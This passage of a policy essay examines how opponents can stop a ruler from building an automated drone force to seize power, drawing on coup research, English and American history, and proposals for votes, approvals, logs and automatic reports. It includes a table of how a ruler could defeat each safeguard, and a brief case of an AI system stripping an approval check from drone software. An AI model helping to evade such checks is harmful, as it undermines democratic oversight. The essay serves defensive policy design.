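| Change to the example | Value of acting now | Acting now is better if the chance of abuse is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 84% |
| Acting now succeeds 70% of the time | 40 | 63% |
| Acting now succeeds 30% of the time | 0 | Never better |
| A ruler who never abuses the force still extracts concessions, so waiting yields 60 instead of 100 | 20 | 73% |
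| 70% success, and the same concessions | 40 | 36% |
| If the ruler abuses the force, opponents can still act with a 50% chance of success | 20 | Never better |

The concessions quantify Fearon's point. If even a well-meaning ruler would use the force to extract concessions, opponents lose something by waiting, whatever the ruler intends, so they need less evidence of a plot before they act.

The last row depends on how quickly the opposition weakens. In the original example, opponents get 5 under an abusive ruler, which is the value of a late attempt if its chance of success has fallen to 35 percent (0.35 × 100 − 30 = 5). If a late attempt were as likely to succeed as an early one, opponents would gain nothing by acting on suspicion and could wait for proof. With an automated force, their chances probably fall every month, because machines are replacing the soldiers who might refuse orders.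 The delay itself therefore gives opponents a reason to act before they are sure.

The example also treats acting as a single, high-stakes gamble. Opponents risk much less by filing a lawsuit or demanding to inspect the software than by attempting a coup, and if one approach fails, they can still try another. They can ask for an inspection without being 84 percent sure of a plot.

### What soldiers do when a ruler creates a rival force

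Among a ruler's opponents, army officers are best able to act first. Rulers have often given them a reason to do so by counterbalancing, which means creating a second armed force, outside the regular army's command, to protect the ruler. *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021) describes the political scientist Erica De Bruin's data on 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and coup participants' memoirs. She also studied 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed.

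In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. The main reason is that some soldiers resist the coup. Members of a presidential guard, for instance, can expect a new government to demote or disband them, so they have a motive to fight for the old one.

However, De Bruin did not find fewer coup attempts against these rulers. The odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. She attributes this to the regular army's resentment of the new force.

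The officers in De Bruin's data faced worse odds against a ruler with counterbalancing forces and attempted coups anyway, which counts against the argument that a delay deters people by making success less likely. Perhaps the worse odds discouraged some officers while resentment provoked others. A president without that resentment might be easier to deter.

A coup may still be unlikely even after the odds of one increase. In an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin said there had been more than 50 coup attempts worldwide in the previous two decades. That is about 2.5 a year, or roughly a 1.3 percent annual chance for each country. If creating a new force tripled that chance (a made-up figure), the average country would have about a 4 percent chance of an attempt in the following year. Rulers who create such forces are probably in more danger than average,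 but the army would usually not step in to save civilians who waited for it.

The new force may not have caused the increase. A ruler who already fears a coup is more likely to create such a force, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* notes that De Bruin could not rule out this explanation. Other research conflicts with hers. *Coup-proofing*, a study of how to measure these strategies, cites a 2012 article by a scholar named Powell, which found that paramilitary forces made coup attempts significantly less likely.

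### Guards, militias and police

The kind of force seems to matter. When De Bruin separated her data by type, new popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. New presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect.

She also compared four rulers who created new forces. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard with Soviet help. The army was neither badly paid nor poorly equipped by African standards, according to Dowse in *Military and Police Rule*, but the conspirators who overthrew Nkrumah in 1966 feared that he would come to favor the guard over regular units. In Mali, Modibo Keïta developed a popular militia, and army officers overthrew him in 1968. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police instead, and both stayed in power for many years.

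Four countries are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Ghana fits the statistics poorly because guards in general did not raise the risk. The explanation may be that soldiers react to whether a new force looks like a replacement for them. Militarized police mostly do work that armies don't want, while a militia or a favored regiment competes with the army for weapons and status.

If so, a ruler could reduce the risk of a coup by presenting the first automated weapons as police or border equipment. The disguise would get harder to keep up as the machines took over the infantry's work. Soldiers would then have a stronger motive for a coup than Nkrumah's officers had, because an automated force could take all their jobs, not just their privileges as a rival regiment could.

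Opponents would also have more reason to act early. A human guard can start protecting a ruler as soon as it has rifles, but drones can't protect anyone until their software is finished. Once they work, they will resist a coup without needing the incentives that De Bruin found among human guards. An army that means to stop the ruler should therefore do so before the first drones enter service.

If the opposition waits until the force is half built, the result may be civil war. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes it more likely. In one comparison, she contrasts a bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with a 1965 coup there that escalated into civil war.

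### Whether striking first protects democracy

A successful coup could stop the ruler and still end democracy. The officers who took over would control the factory, the designs and any finished drones, and might complete the force for themselves.

Past coups give little reason to trust that officers who remove a ruler will restore democracy. *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson, 2016) found that coups against elected leaders tend to bring authoritarian institutions, unlike many coups against autocrats. Holger Albrecht and his co-authors found that coups led by the most senior officers are much more likely to succeed than those led by lower ranks, but rarely open the way to democracy. So the officers with the best chance of stopping the ruler may be among the least likely to restore free elections.

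Nord and Lindberg base their warning against irregular removal on *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* (2022), an article by Matthew Cleary and Aykut Öztürk. It concerns opponents who, as in the example above, can't be sure how far an elected leader will go. The article links attempts to remove such a leader by irregular means, such as a coup, to a higher risk that democracy breaks down. But opponents may turn to a coup because democracy is already close to collapse, and in that case the link would overstate how much the coup contributed to the breakdown.

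A failed coup can also give a ruler more power. Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 and found that dictators often concentrate power in their own hands quickly after surviving a coup attempt. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars did not have this effect. They argue that a failed coup reveals a threat from inside the regime, which gives the dictator a motive and an opportunity to act against former allies.

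Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, found that autocrats also tend to add rival security forces after failed coups, though the effect was moderate. Creating such a force normally risks retaliation by the army, and the period after a failed coup may be one of the safer times to do it. Opponents who strike at a ruler on weak evidence and fail could therefore lead the ruler to build the automated force they were trying to prevent.

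Laura Gamboa, a political scientist, compared the opponents of two elected presidents, Hugo Chávez, who took office in Venezuela in 1999, and Álvaro Uribe, who took office in Colombia in 2002. Both presidents were popular and tried to weaken the limits on their power. Gamboa argues that Colombia's democracy survived and Venezuela's did not partly because the presidents' opponents chose different ways to fight them.

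Chávez's opponents tried to force him out early. In April 2002 military officers removed him, and the business leader who took his place dissolved the legislature and the supreme court. Loyal soldiers brought Chávez back within two days. That December a strike shut down much of the state oil company, and the government fired more than 18,000 of the company's workers. In 2005 the main opposition parties boycotted the legislative election, which left Chávez's allies with every seat. After each defeat, his opponents had less influence in an institution where they had once been strong, and he was still president when he died in 2013.

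Uribe's opponents used their minority in Congress to slow his bills, record violations of procedure and take their objections to the Constitutional Court. When his supporters proposed a referendum to let him run for a third term in a row, the court struck it down in February 2010 because of violations in the campaign's finances and in Congress. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

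Chávez may have been harder to stop, since he had already replaced the constitution in 1999 and later had large oil revenues to spend, while Colombia had a strong court. But Gamboa argues that Venezuela's opposition still had considerable resources when it chose a coup. Four months after the coup, the supreme court refused to try four officers accused of leading it, and Chávez's allies did not enlarge the court until 2004. Still, the comparison involves only two countries, and nobody can know whether patience would have worked in Venezuela.

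Uribe's opponents also had almost eight years. Nord and Lindberg note that when democracies avoid breakdown, the leader has typically made a serious mistake, such as mismanaging the economy or allowing high-level corruption. Opponents with eight usable months can't count on such a mistake in time. They can use the Colombians' methods but can't wait as long, so they would need to start with hearings and lawsuits at the first visible sign. Those steps take little of their strength and would produce some of the evidence they need before risking anything more drastic.

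### What the ruler does first

The ruler can make the same calculations as the opposition and may decide to strike first. Fearon compares this problem to that of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

In Fearon's model, no peaceful agreement is safe if the advantage of attacking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 70 percent of the time, so each side's chance of winning is 40 percentage points higher if it attacks than if it waits. If fighting costs each side the equivalent of 15 points, the combined cost is 30, and both have a reason to attack. Fearon doubted that leaders often face such a stark choice. He thought a first-strike advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

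A ruler's most obvious first move is to purge the officers who might lead a coup. After a coup attempt failed in Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan purged the military and the public service, arrested political opponents and shut down media organizations. A ruler building an unchecked force would want to purge officers before any coup attempt, but doing so without an excuse could provoke one.

How long a ruler has held power also affects when it is safest to start building the force. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Where rulers had taken measures against coups, plotters struck either just after power changed hands or after a ruler had been in office excessively long. A ruler might therefore wait out the dangerous first months in office before giving soldiers a new grievance.

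Emergency powers can remove several remedies at once. Depending on the country's laws, they may let a ruler ban protests, detain critics, censor reports about the factory or postpone an election. A ruler can declare an emergency in a day, while most of the remedies it blocks take months.

The ruler can also use loyal human units until the machines are ready. A few thousand well-paid guards could protect the factory and arrest legislators or the people who control the approvals. The ruler needs their loyalty for only 18 months, and that may cost less than buying it for life.

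But the ruler cannot credibly promise to keep these guards on after the automated force is ready, because they will no longer be needed. Forethought warns that machines could replace even a coup's loyal supporters. Hitler turned on his own storm troopers in 1934, when he needed the army more than them. Guards who understand this may demand their money in advance or change sides before the machines arrive. The opposition could try to persuade the guards that they are at risk.

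Each of these moves also reveals the ruler's plan. In the earlier example, a patient ruler left opponents with eight usable months out of 18. If the ruler instead arrests the leaders of the legislature in month three, everyone knows what is happening, and opponents have the remaining 15 months to act. The arrests help the ruler only if they weaken the opposition more than the extra seven months strengthen it. A ruler who is confident of keeping the work hidden will probably prefer to do nothing unusual.

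Fearon points out that a rising country may have a reason to limit its new strength, because doing so can save it from an attack. A ruler who wants the weapons only for defense could similarly keep the authorization check in them and let the opposition choose some of the people who give the approvals. Removing a check built into the hardware would be slow and conspicuous, unlike breaking a promise.

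Opponents could treat a ruler's refusal of such an arrangement as evidence of a plot. Suppose nine in ten rulers who were planning to seize power would refuse it, and three in ten of the other rulers would also refuse because they worried about speed or secrecy in wartime. Opponents who already put the chance of a plot at 75 percent would raise it to 90 percent after a refusal. That is above the 84 percent at which acting first becomes worthwhile in the original example, so even an innocent ruler who refused would run a serious risk of opponents acting first.

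## Laws that force a decision before a new force is ready

Opponents can have strong evidence and months to act and still do nothing, because each waits for the others. Mussolini's opponents waited like this for 207 days in 1924. One answer is a law that requires a legislature to vote by a certain date on whether a ruler may keep an army. England adopted such a law in 1689, after a king had kept an enlarged army for three years without calling Parliament, and the United States wrote a version into its constitution.

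### Why opponents wait for each other

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast models the problem with a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can survive resistance from either group alone but not from both together. When the ruler violates people's rights, each group has to guess whether the other will resist.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has property worth 10 and the ruler takes 3 from each. Resisting costs a group 1, and the groups get their property back only if both resist. If both resist, each ends up with 9. If neither does, each has 7, and a group that resists alone has 6. If *q* is the chance that the other group will resist, resisting is worthwhile when

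9*q* + 6(1 − *q*) > 7, or *q* > 1/3.

Two groups that both hate the ruler will stay at home if each puts the other's chance of resisting at 30 percent.

A ruler who moves gradually makes resistance even less likely. If the ruler takes half a unit six times, each group loses less from a single step than it would by resisting, so neither would resist, even if it were sure of the other's help. A group that foresaw all six steps would want to resist the first, but it would have to convince the other group that five more were coming.

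The ruler can also take from one group and pay the other. If one group loses 3 and the other gains 1, the group that gains is worse off resisting, unless it expects to be the next target. Weingast thinks citizens have difficulty overcoming such asymmetries without a way to coordinate. Louis-Napoleon gained from a similar split in 1851, after he offered the left broader voting rights.

In Weingast's account, limits on a ruler last when citizens agree beforehand on what counts as a violation. Each group can then expect the others to resist a violation, and a ruler who knows this has a reason to respect the limits. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) extend the idea to law in general. They argue that people can punish wrongdoing together without a central enforcer, as long as some institution has set clear, stable and public rules for what deserves punishment.

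Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, test this kind of theory on the charter that limited the powers of English kings. King John broke the original 1215 charter within 90 days, but the version that his son reissued in 1225 lasted. They conclude that such limits hold only if they are clear and public, benefit every group whose help a rebellion would need, and leave the ruler better off than fighting would. The 1215 charter let 25 barons seize the king's castles if he broke it, and the reissued versions omitted that clause. An authorization check that put the opposition in charge of the army might fail as the first charter did. A ruler would have more reason to accept one that left the armed forces free to defend the country.

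The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and people can argue for months about what is appropriate. A law that requires seven approvals is much easier to police, because a ruler who lowers the number to six has plainly broken it.

A fixed date also means that opponents no longer have to agree on which small step to resist, because everyone has known for years when the vote will take place. If the army's funds or legal authority run out without a new vote, the ruler has to find a majority to continue, whereas with an impeachment or a new law, opponents have to find a majority to stop the ruler.

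### James II's army

James II, a Catholic, became king of mostly Protestant England in February 1685. Most members of his first Parliament were Tories, who supported the crown and the Church of England. They were obedient and generous at first and voted him taxes for life, according to UK Parliament's *The reign of James II*. After defeating a rebellion that summer, James more than doubled the size of the army, according to the National Army Museum's *The ‘Glorious Revolution’*.

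After Parliament refused to exempt Catholics from the Test Act, which kept them out of public office and army commissions, James suspended it on November 20, 1685, until February 10, according to British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 14*. He kept extending the suspension and dissolved Parliament in July 1687. His existing taxes just about covered the larger army, so he did not need to call another Parliament.

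Over the next three years James appointed Catholic officers where he could, and many of the old Protestant officers resigned or lost their posts. He quartered soldiers on towns that defied him. In October 1686 he stationed three troops of dragoons in Gloucester and had them enrolled as voters to help elect a Catholic mayor. Catholics never made up more than about a tenth of the army, so people worried mostly about what he would do next. English officers had seen his commander in Ireland purge thousands of Protestants and feared they would be next.

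James's opponents united only after he had alienated both parties. The Whigs had tried to keep him from inheriting the throne, and the Tories had opposed them. By 1688 the Tories feared for their church and the Whigs for Parliament's independence, and they agreed to act together, according to *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*. Under Weingast's model, which he applies to this case, James could ignore one party while he had the support of the other.

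On June 30, 1688, seven of James's leading opponents invited his son-in-law William of Orange, the Dutch ruler, to bring an army to England. In their letter, which is in a document collection on Project Gutenberg, they explained that they wanted to act early because, like Fearon's declining powers, they expected to grow weaker every day. They thought James would probably replace many of the army's officers and soldiers within a year, and would then use force if a packed parliament did not give him what he wanted. They believed the army was still divided and that many officers stayed only for the pay.

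The seven estimated that 19 out of 20 people wanted a change but would rise only if somebody protected them while they organized. They could not check this figure because it was unsafe to sound out many people in advance. They also admitted that some of their allies disagreed about the timing.

William had his own reasons to come, mainly that he wanted English troops and money for his war against France. He landed in Devon on November 5 with 14,000 soldiers. The clergyman Gilbert Burnet, who was with him, wrote that a week passed before any local gentlemen joined. Those who came signed a pledge to stay, which made it harder for them to back out and easier for others to join.

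The first officers to desert James took few soldiers with them. In one attempt, many of the men rode back after hearing a rumor of betrayal. Courtiers told James that this proved his army's loyalty. He had about twice as many men as William, but he lost his nerve and ordered a retreat on November 23. That night his ablest commander, John Churchill, defected to William. Of the 30,000 men James had ordered to gather at Salisbury, only 4,000 were left by December 10, and he fled the country. The museum's historians think he was probably wrong to distrust his army before the retreat. If so, the defections hurt James mainly by frightening him, which could not have happened to a ruler whose soldiers were machines.

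James's opponents had more than three years of warning and still needed a foreign army, partly because the law gave them no occasion to act. The king decided when Parliament met, and his taxes did not expire. In the model that Desierto and Koyama apply to the revolution in *The political power of civil society*, ordinary citizens cannot depose a ruler directly, but their discontent can make governing so difficult that powerful people change sides. An unchecked automated force would make it easier to govern a discontented population.

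### The law of 1689

The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The Mutiny Act, reproduced in British History Online's *William and Mary, 1688*, let courts-martial punish soldiers for mutiny and desertion, but only from April 12 to November 10, 1689. Without it, the crown had to rely on the ordinary courts, which Parliament thought too slow to keep an army together. A king who wanted a disciplined army therefore had to go back to Parliament.

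Parliament let the first act expire, and the second did not receive royal assent until December 23, according to The Grub Street Project's *An Act for punishing officers or soldiers who shall mutiny or desert*. The army remained in existence during the six weeks between the two acts. In the following years Parliament extended the law for short periods. British History Online's *William and Mary, 1694* shows an extension of one year. William also needed new funding every year for his war, and he agreed to summon Parliament annually to get it. It is hard to say how much of Parliament's new power came from the law and how much from the cost of the war.

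The Mutiny Act worked because a ruler needed a law against desertion to keep an army together. Drones do not desert, so a ruler who commands them loses nothing when such a law expires. An equivalent law would have to cut off something drones need, such as money, spare parts or the digital keys that let them operate. Checked weapons could be built to stop working on a set date unless the legislature renewed their keys. This would not stop an unchecked force built without such keys, and generals would object that an enemy could wait for that date to attack.

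### Hamilton and the Anti-Federalists

The US Constitution lets Congress raise armies but forbids it to fund them for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in *Federalist* No. 26, one of the newspaper essays he helped write in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. He reviewed the English precedent, including James II's army of 30,000 men, and then made an argument about delay.

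Hamilton wrote that an army large enough to threaten the country's liberty could be formed only by "progressive augmentations". That would take years, during which Congress would have to vote on the army repeatedly "in the face of their constituents". Every two years voters would elect a new House, and state legislatures would choose some new senators. To succeed, the president and Congress would have to keep up a conspiracy through these changes, and every new member would have to join it on arrival. Hamilton thought at least one member would surely warn the public.

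He also addressed the objection that a president who already had a large enough army could use it to raise money without Congress. He asked in reply on what pretext a president could get such an army in peacetime. That was a good answer in 1787, when the United States had only a few hundred soldiers, but it is weak when governments have ordinary military reasons to buy drones by the hundred thousand.

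Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, doubted that the votes would restrain anyone. One, writing as Federal Farmer, had already predicted that an army, once raised, would have little difficulty getting Congress to keep paying for it. Another, writing as Brutus, warned in January 1788 that an army might also overthrow the legislature that had created it, as Julius Caesar's and Oliver Cromwell's had done. A vote every two years would not prevent that. Brutus proposed to ban peacetime armies, apart from guards for arsenals and frontier posts, unless two thirds of both houses agreed.

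There is some historical evidence for each side. No American army has overthrown Congress, but Congress has renewed the army's funds for more than two centuries, and members rarely treat the vote as a decision about whether to have an army. Opponents learn little about what others think from a vote that always passes.

The House once used its power over money to protest the use of soldiers at home. In 1877 its Democratic majority refused to fund the army while the president could use troops to prop up Republican governments in the South. Pay stopped at the end of June and did not resume until November. But the soldiers stayed in service unpaid, and that July they helped put down a national railway strike. In 1878 Congress added a provision to the next army funding bill that banned using the army to enforce the law without Congress's permission. The refusal to fund the army helped opponents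 get this clear rule, which still exists as the Posse Comitatus Act.

The two-year limit may not cover an automated force's weapons. In 1904 the US solicitor general, Henry Hoyt, advised that it applies to money for raising and supporting an army in the strict sense, but not to money for the army's equipment. Attorney General Tom Clark relied on this advice in 1948, when he found no legal objection to buying military aircraft with money that never expired. Congress now usually gives the Pentagon three years to commit money for weapons. These are the opinions of government lawyers rather than court rulings, and they made more sense when equipment was useless without soldiers. If machines replace soldiers, a ruler raises an army by buying equipment, and on Hoyt's reading the limit would not apply to those purchases.

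### A build that fits between two votes

Even if the limit covered drones, it would work only against a slow build. A ruler whose rebuild takes longer than two years has to get through at least one vote on funds and one House election, but a ruler who can build faster may avoid both.

Suppose a president wins office in November 2028 and Congress approves two years of funding in March 2029. An 18-month build that starts the next day would end in September 2030, two months before the next House election and six months before the next funding vote. More frequent funding votes would help, as the table shows for a ruler who starts building the day after a vote.

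| Rebuild delay (months) | Votes during the build, if held every two years | Votes during the build, if held every year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

A vote also has to come late enough for members to know what they are voting on. In the earlier example of an 18-month build, opponents agree on the danger in month ten. If the annual vote falls in month 12, they have had two months to prepare. If it falls in month five, before any visible sign of the danger, they will probably approve the money along with everyone else. As with elections, opponents can be sure of a vote within the eight usable months only if votes are held at least every eight months.

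As production got faster, opponents would need more frequent votes, but no legislature will vote on its army every two months. Lawmakers could tie votes to quantities rather than dates. If the law required a vote before every additional 5,000 autonomous weapons, a ruler who wanted 30,000 would need six votes, however fast the factory worked. This is close to Hamilton's idea, since he expected the army's growth to attract attention. But somebody outside the government would have to count the weapons, and a ruler might build the factory first and postpone the counted purchases until the last few weeks.

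### Annual defense bills

Forethought's policy article suggests adding provisions to the bills that Congress has to pass every year for the military and the intelligence agencies. This is easier than passing a separate law, and Congress passes fewer and fewer other bills. The article also proposes a cap on how much autonomous force one person can command, and geofencing, which stops a weapon from working outside a permitted area. Geofencing that kept weapons bought for a foreign war from working in the country's own cities would help even when the stated purpose of the purchase was true.

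Putting limits on autonomous weapons in an annual bill forces Congress to vote on them every year. This works best if the permission to buy or use the weapons expires each year, because the program then stops if Congress deadlocks. If the permission is permanent and the ban expires, a deadlock helps the ruler by letting the program continue.

A ruler with a loyal majority can pass the bill without the limits. Brutus's two-thirds rule would make that harder. In 1851, the roughly 300 members of the French Assembly who wanted troops of their own were too few to pass a law, but they could have blocked funding that required a two-thirds vote. The same rule would let a minority delay weapons the country needed for its defense, so most legislatures would probably accept it only for weapons without an authorization check.

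A ruler who loses a funding vote may find the money elsewhere. In 2019 Congress gave Trump much less than he had asked for to build barriers on the Mexican border. He declared a national emergency and took $3.6 billion from military construction projects. Majorities in both houses voted publicly to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the two thirds needed to override him, so the transfer went ahead.

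Private money can also fill a gap in government funding. In October 2025, after Congress had failed to pass new funding, the Pentagon paid troops partly with unspent research money and accepted a private gift of $130 million toward their pay. That sum is a trivial share of the military's wages, but it would buy about 35,000 drones at the price implied by the Drone Dominance Program's budget, which is less than $3,700 each. A ruler with one rich donor may therefore be able to afford a force of small drones without the legislature, which Hamilton could assume was the only body able to pay for an army. Accepting weapons as a gift would, however, raise harder legal questions than accepting money for wages.

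### Approvals, logs and automatic reports

Requiring several people to approve an automated force's orders lengthens the delay but does not force a vote. It shortens the recognition lag only if a refusal becomes public.

Logs could do more to help people recognize a threat. Forethought proposes that governments keep comprehensive logs of how they use AI, and that the law treat these logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. AI suppliers often cannot keep such logs because many government contracts forbid them to retain any data. AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, since they create written records as they work, and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behavior.

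Logs kept under a records law could replace some of the witnesses that automation removes. If an AI system takes the approval step out of a drone's software, no programmer is there to talk about it, but the log would contain the instruction and the changed code. A ruler could still classify the log, or have a friendly company do the work on its own computers, where the law might not apply.

A log helps only if somebody reads it in time, so Forethought also wants suspicious AI behavior to be reported automatically to a body such as a congressional committee or the secret court that approves surveillance warrants. These reports could shorten both the head start and the recognition lag. If a report arrived in month two of the 18-month build and legislators took two more months to agree on what it meant, the usable time would rise from eight months to 14.

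The main weakness of these reports is their secrecy. A judge or a few committee members who may not discuss a report cannot tell other opponents what they know, and in Weingast's model, citizens resist only when they expect others to resist too. Forethought recommends letting whistleblowers in secret programs speak to Congress, which would help somewhat. To force a decision, a law could go further and require the committee to disclose that it has received a serious report, though not the technical details, and to vote on the program within 30 days. Funding would stop if no vote took place.

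Frequent false alarms could ruin such a system, as rumors of a coup did in Paris in 1851. A ruler could encourage them by having harmless programs trigger reports every week.

The table sets out what each proposal does and how a ruler might defeat it.

| Proposal | Main effect | Loyal majority | Emergency powers or funds | Private money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in annual defense bills | Forces a vote | Passes the bill without them | Ruler moves money from other accounts | Donor pays for the weapons |
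| Several people must approve orders | Lengthens the delay | Repeals the rule or picks loyal approvers | Ruler suspends the rule | Donor buys weapons without the check |
| Logs as federal records | Shortens the recognition lag | Never asks to see them | Ruler classifies them | Company does the work on its own computers |
| Automatic reports | Shortens the recognition lag; forces a vote only if the law says so | Ignores the reports | Ruler suspends reporting | Work takes place outside the reporting system |

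A loyal majority is the hardest of these to guard against because it can repeal any ordinary law, but it has to do so in public. If it deletes an approval requirement from the defense bill, opponents have a clear event to respond to, as they would if troops refused an order to fire on protesters. This would happen months before the weapons exist, when remedies that don't depend on the legislature, such as protest and defections, are still available. Emergency funds and private money are more dangerous in this respect because a ruler may be able to use them quietly. Forethought suggests that outside groups build a public tracker of emergency declarations, procurement decisions and changes in what the government classifies, which would make secret spending harder.

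Legislators would find it easier to agree on these rules before a crisis than during one, as the French vote of 1851 suggested. Forethought argues in its 2025 report that even powerful people have an interest in strong safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. The English Parliament passed its law just after James's fall, when Whigs and Tories had both recently feared the same army. Forethought expects that a scandal could create a similar opening in the United States, and wants drafts ready in advance. Investigations of the intelligence agencies in the 1970s led to a surveillance law in this way. Forethought also concedes that some of its rules may slow the military's use of AI, and prefers those that weaken defense little. Logging would probably weaken it least, while a vote before every 5,000 weapons would be harder to justify during a war.
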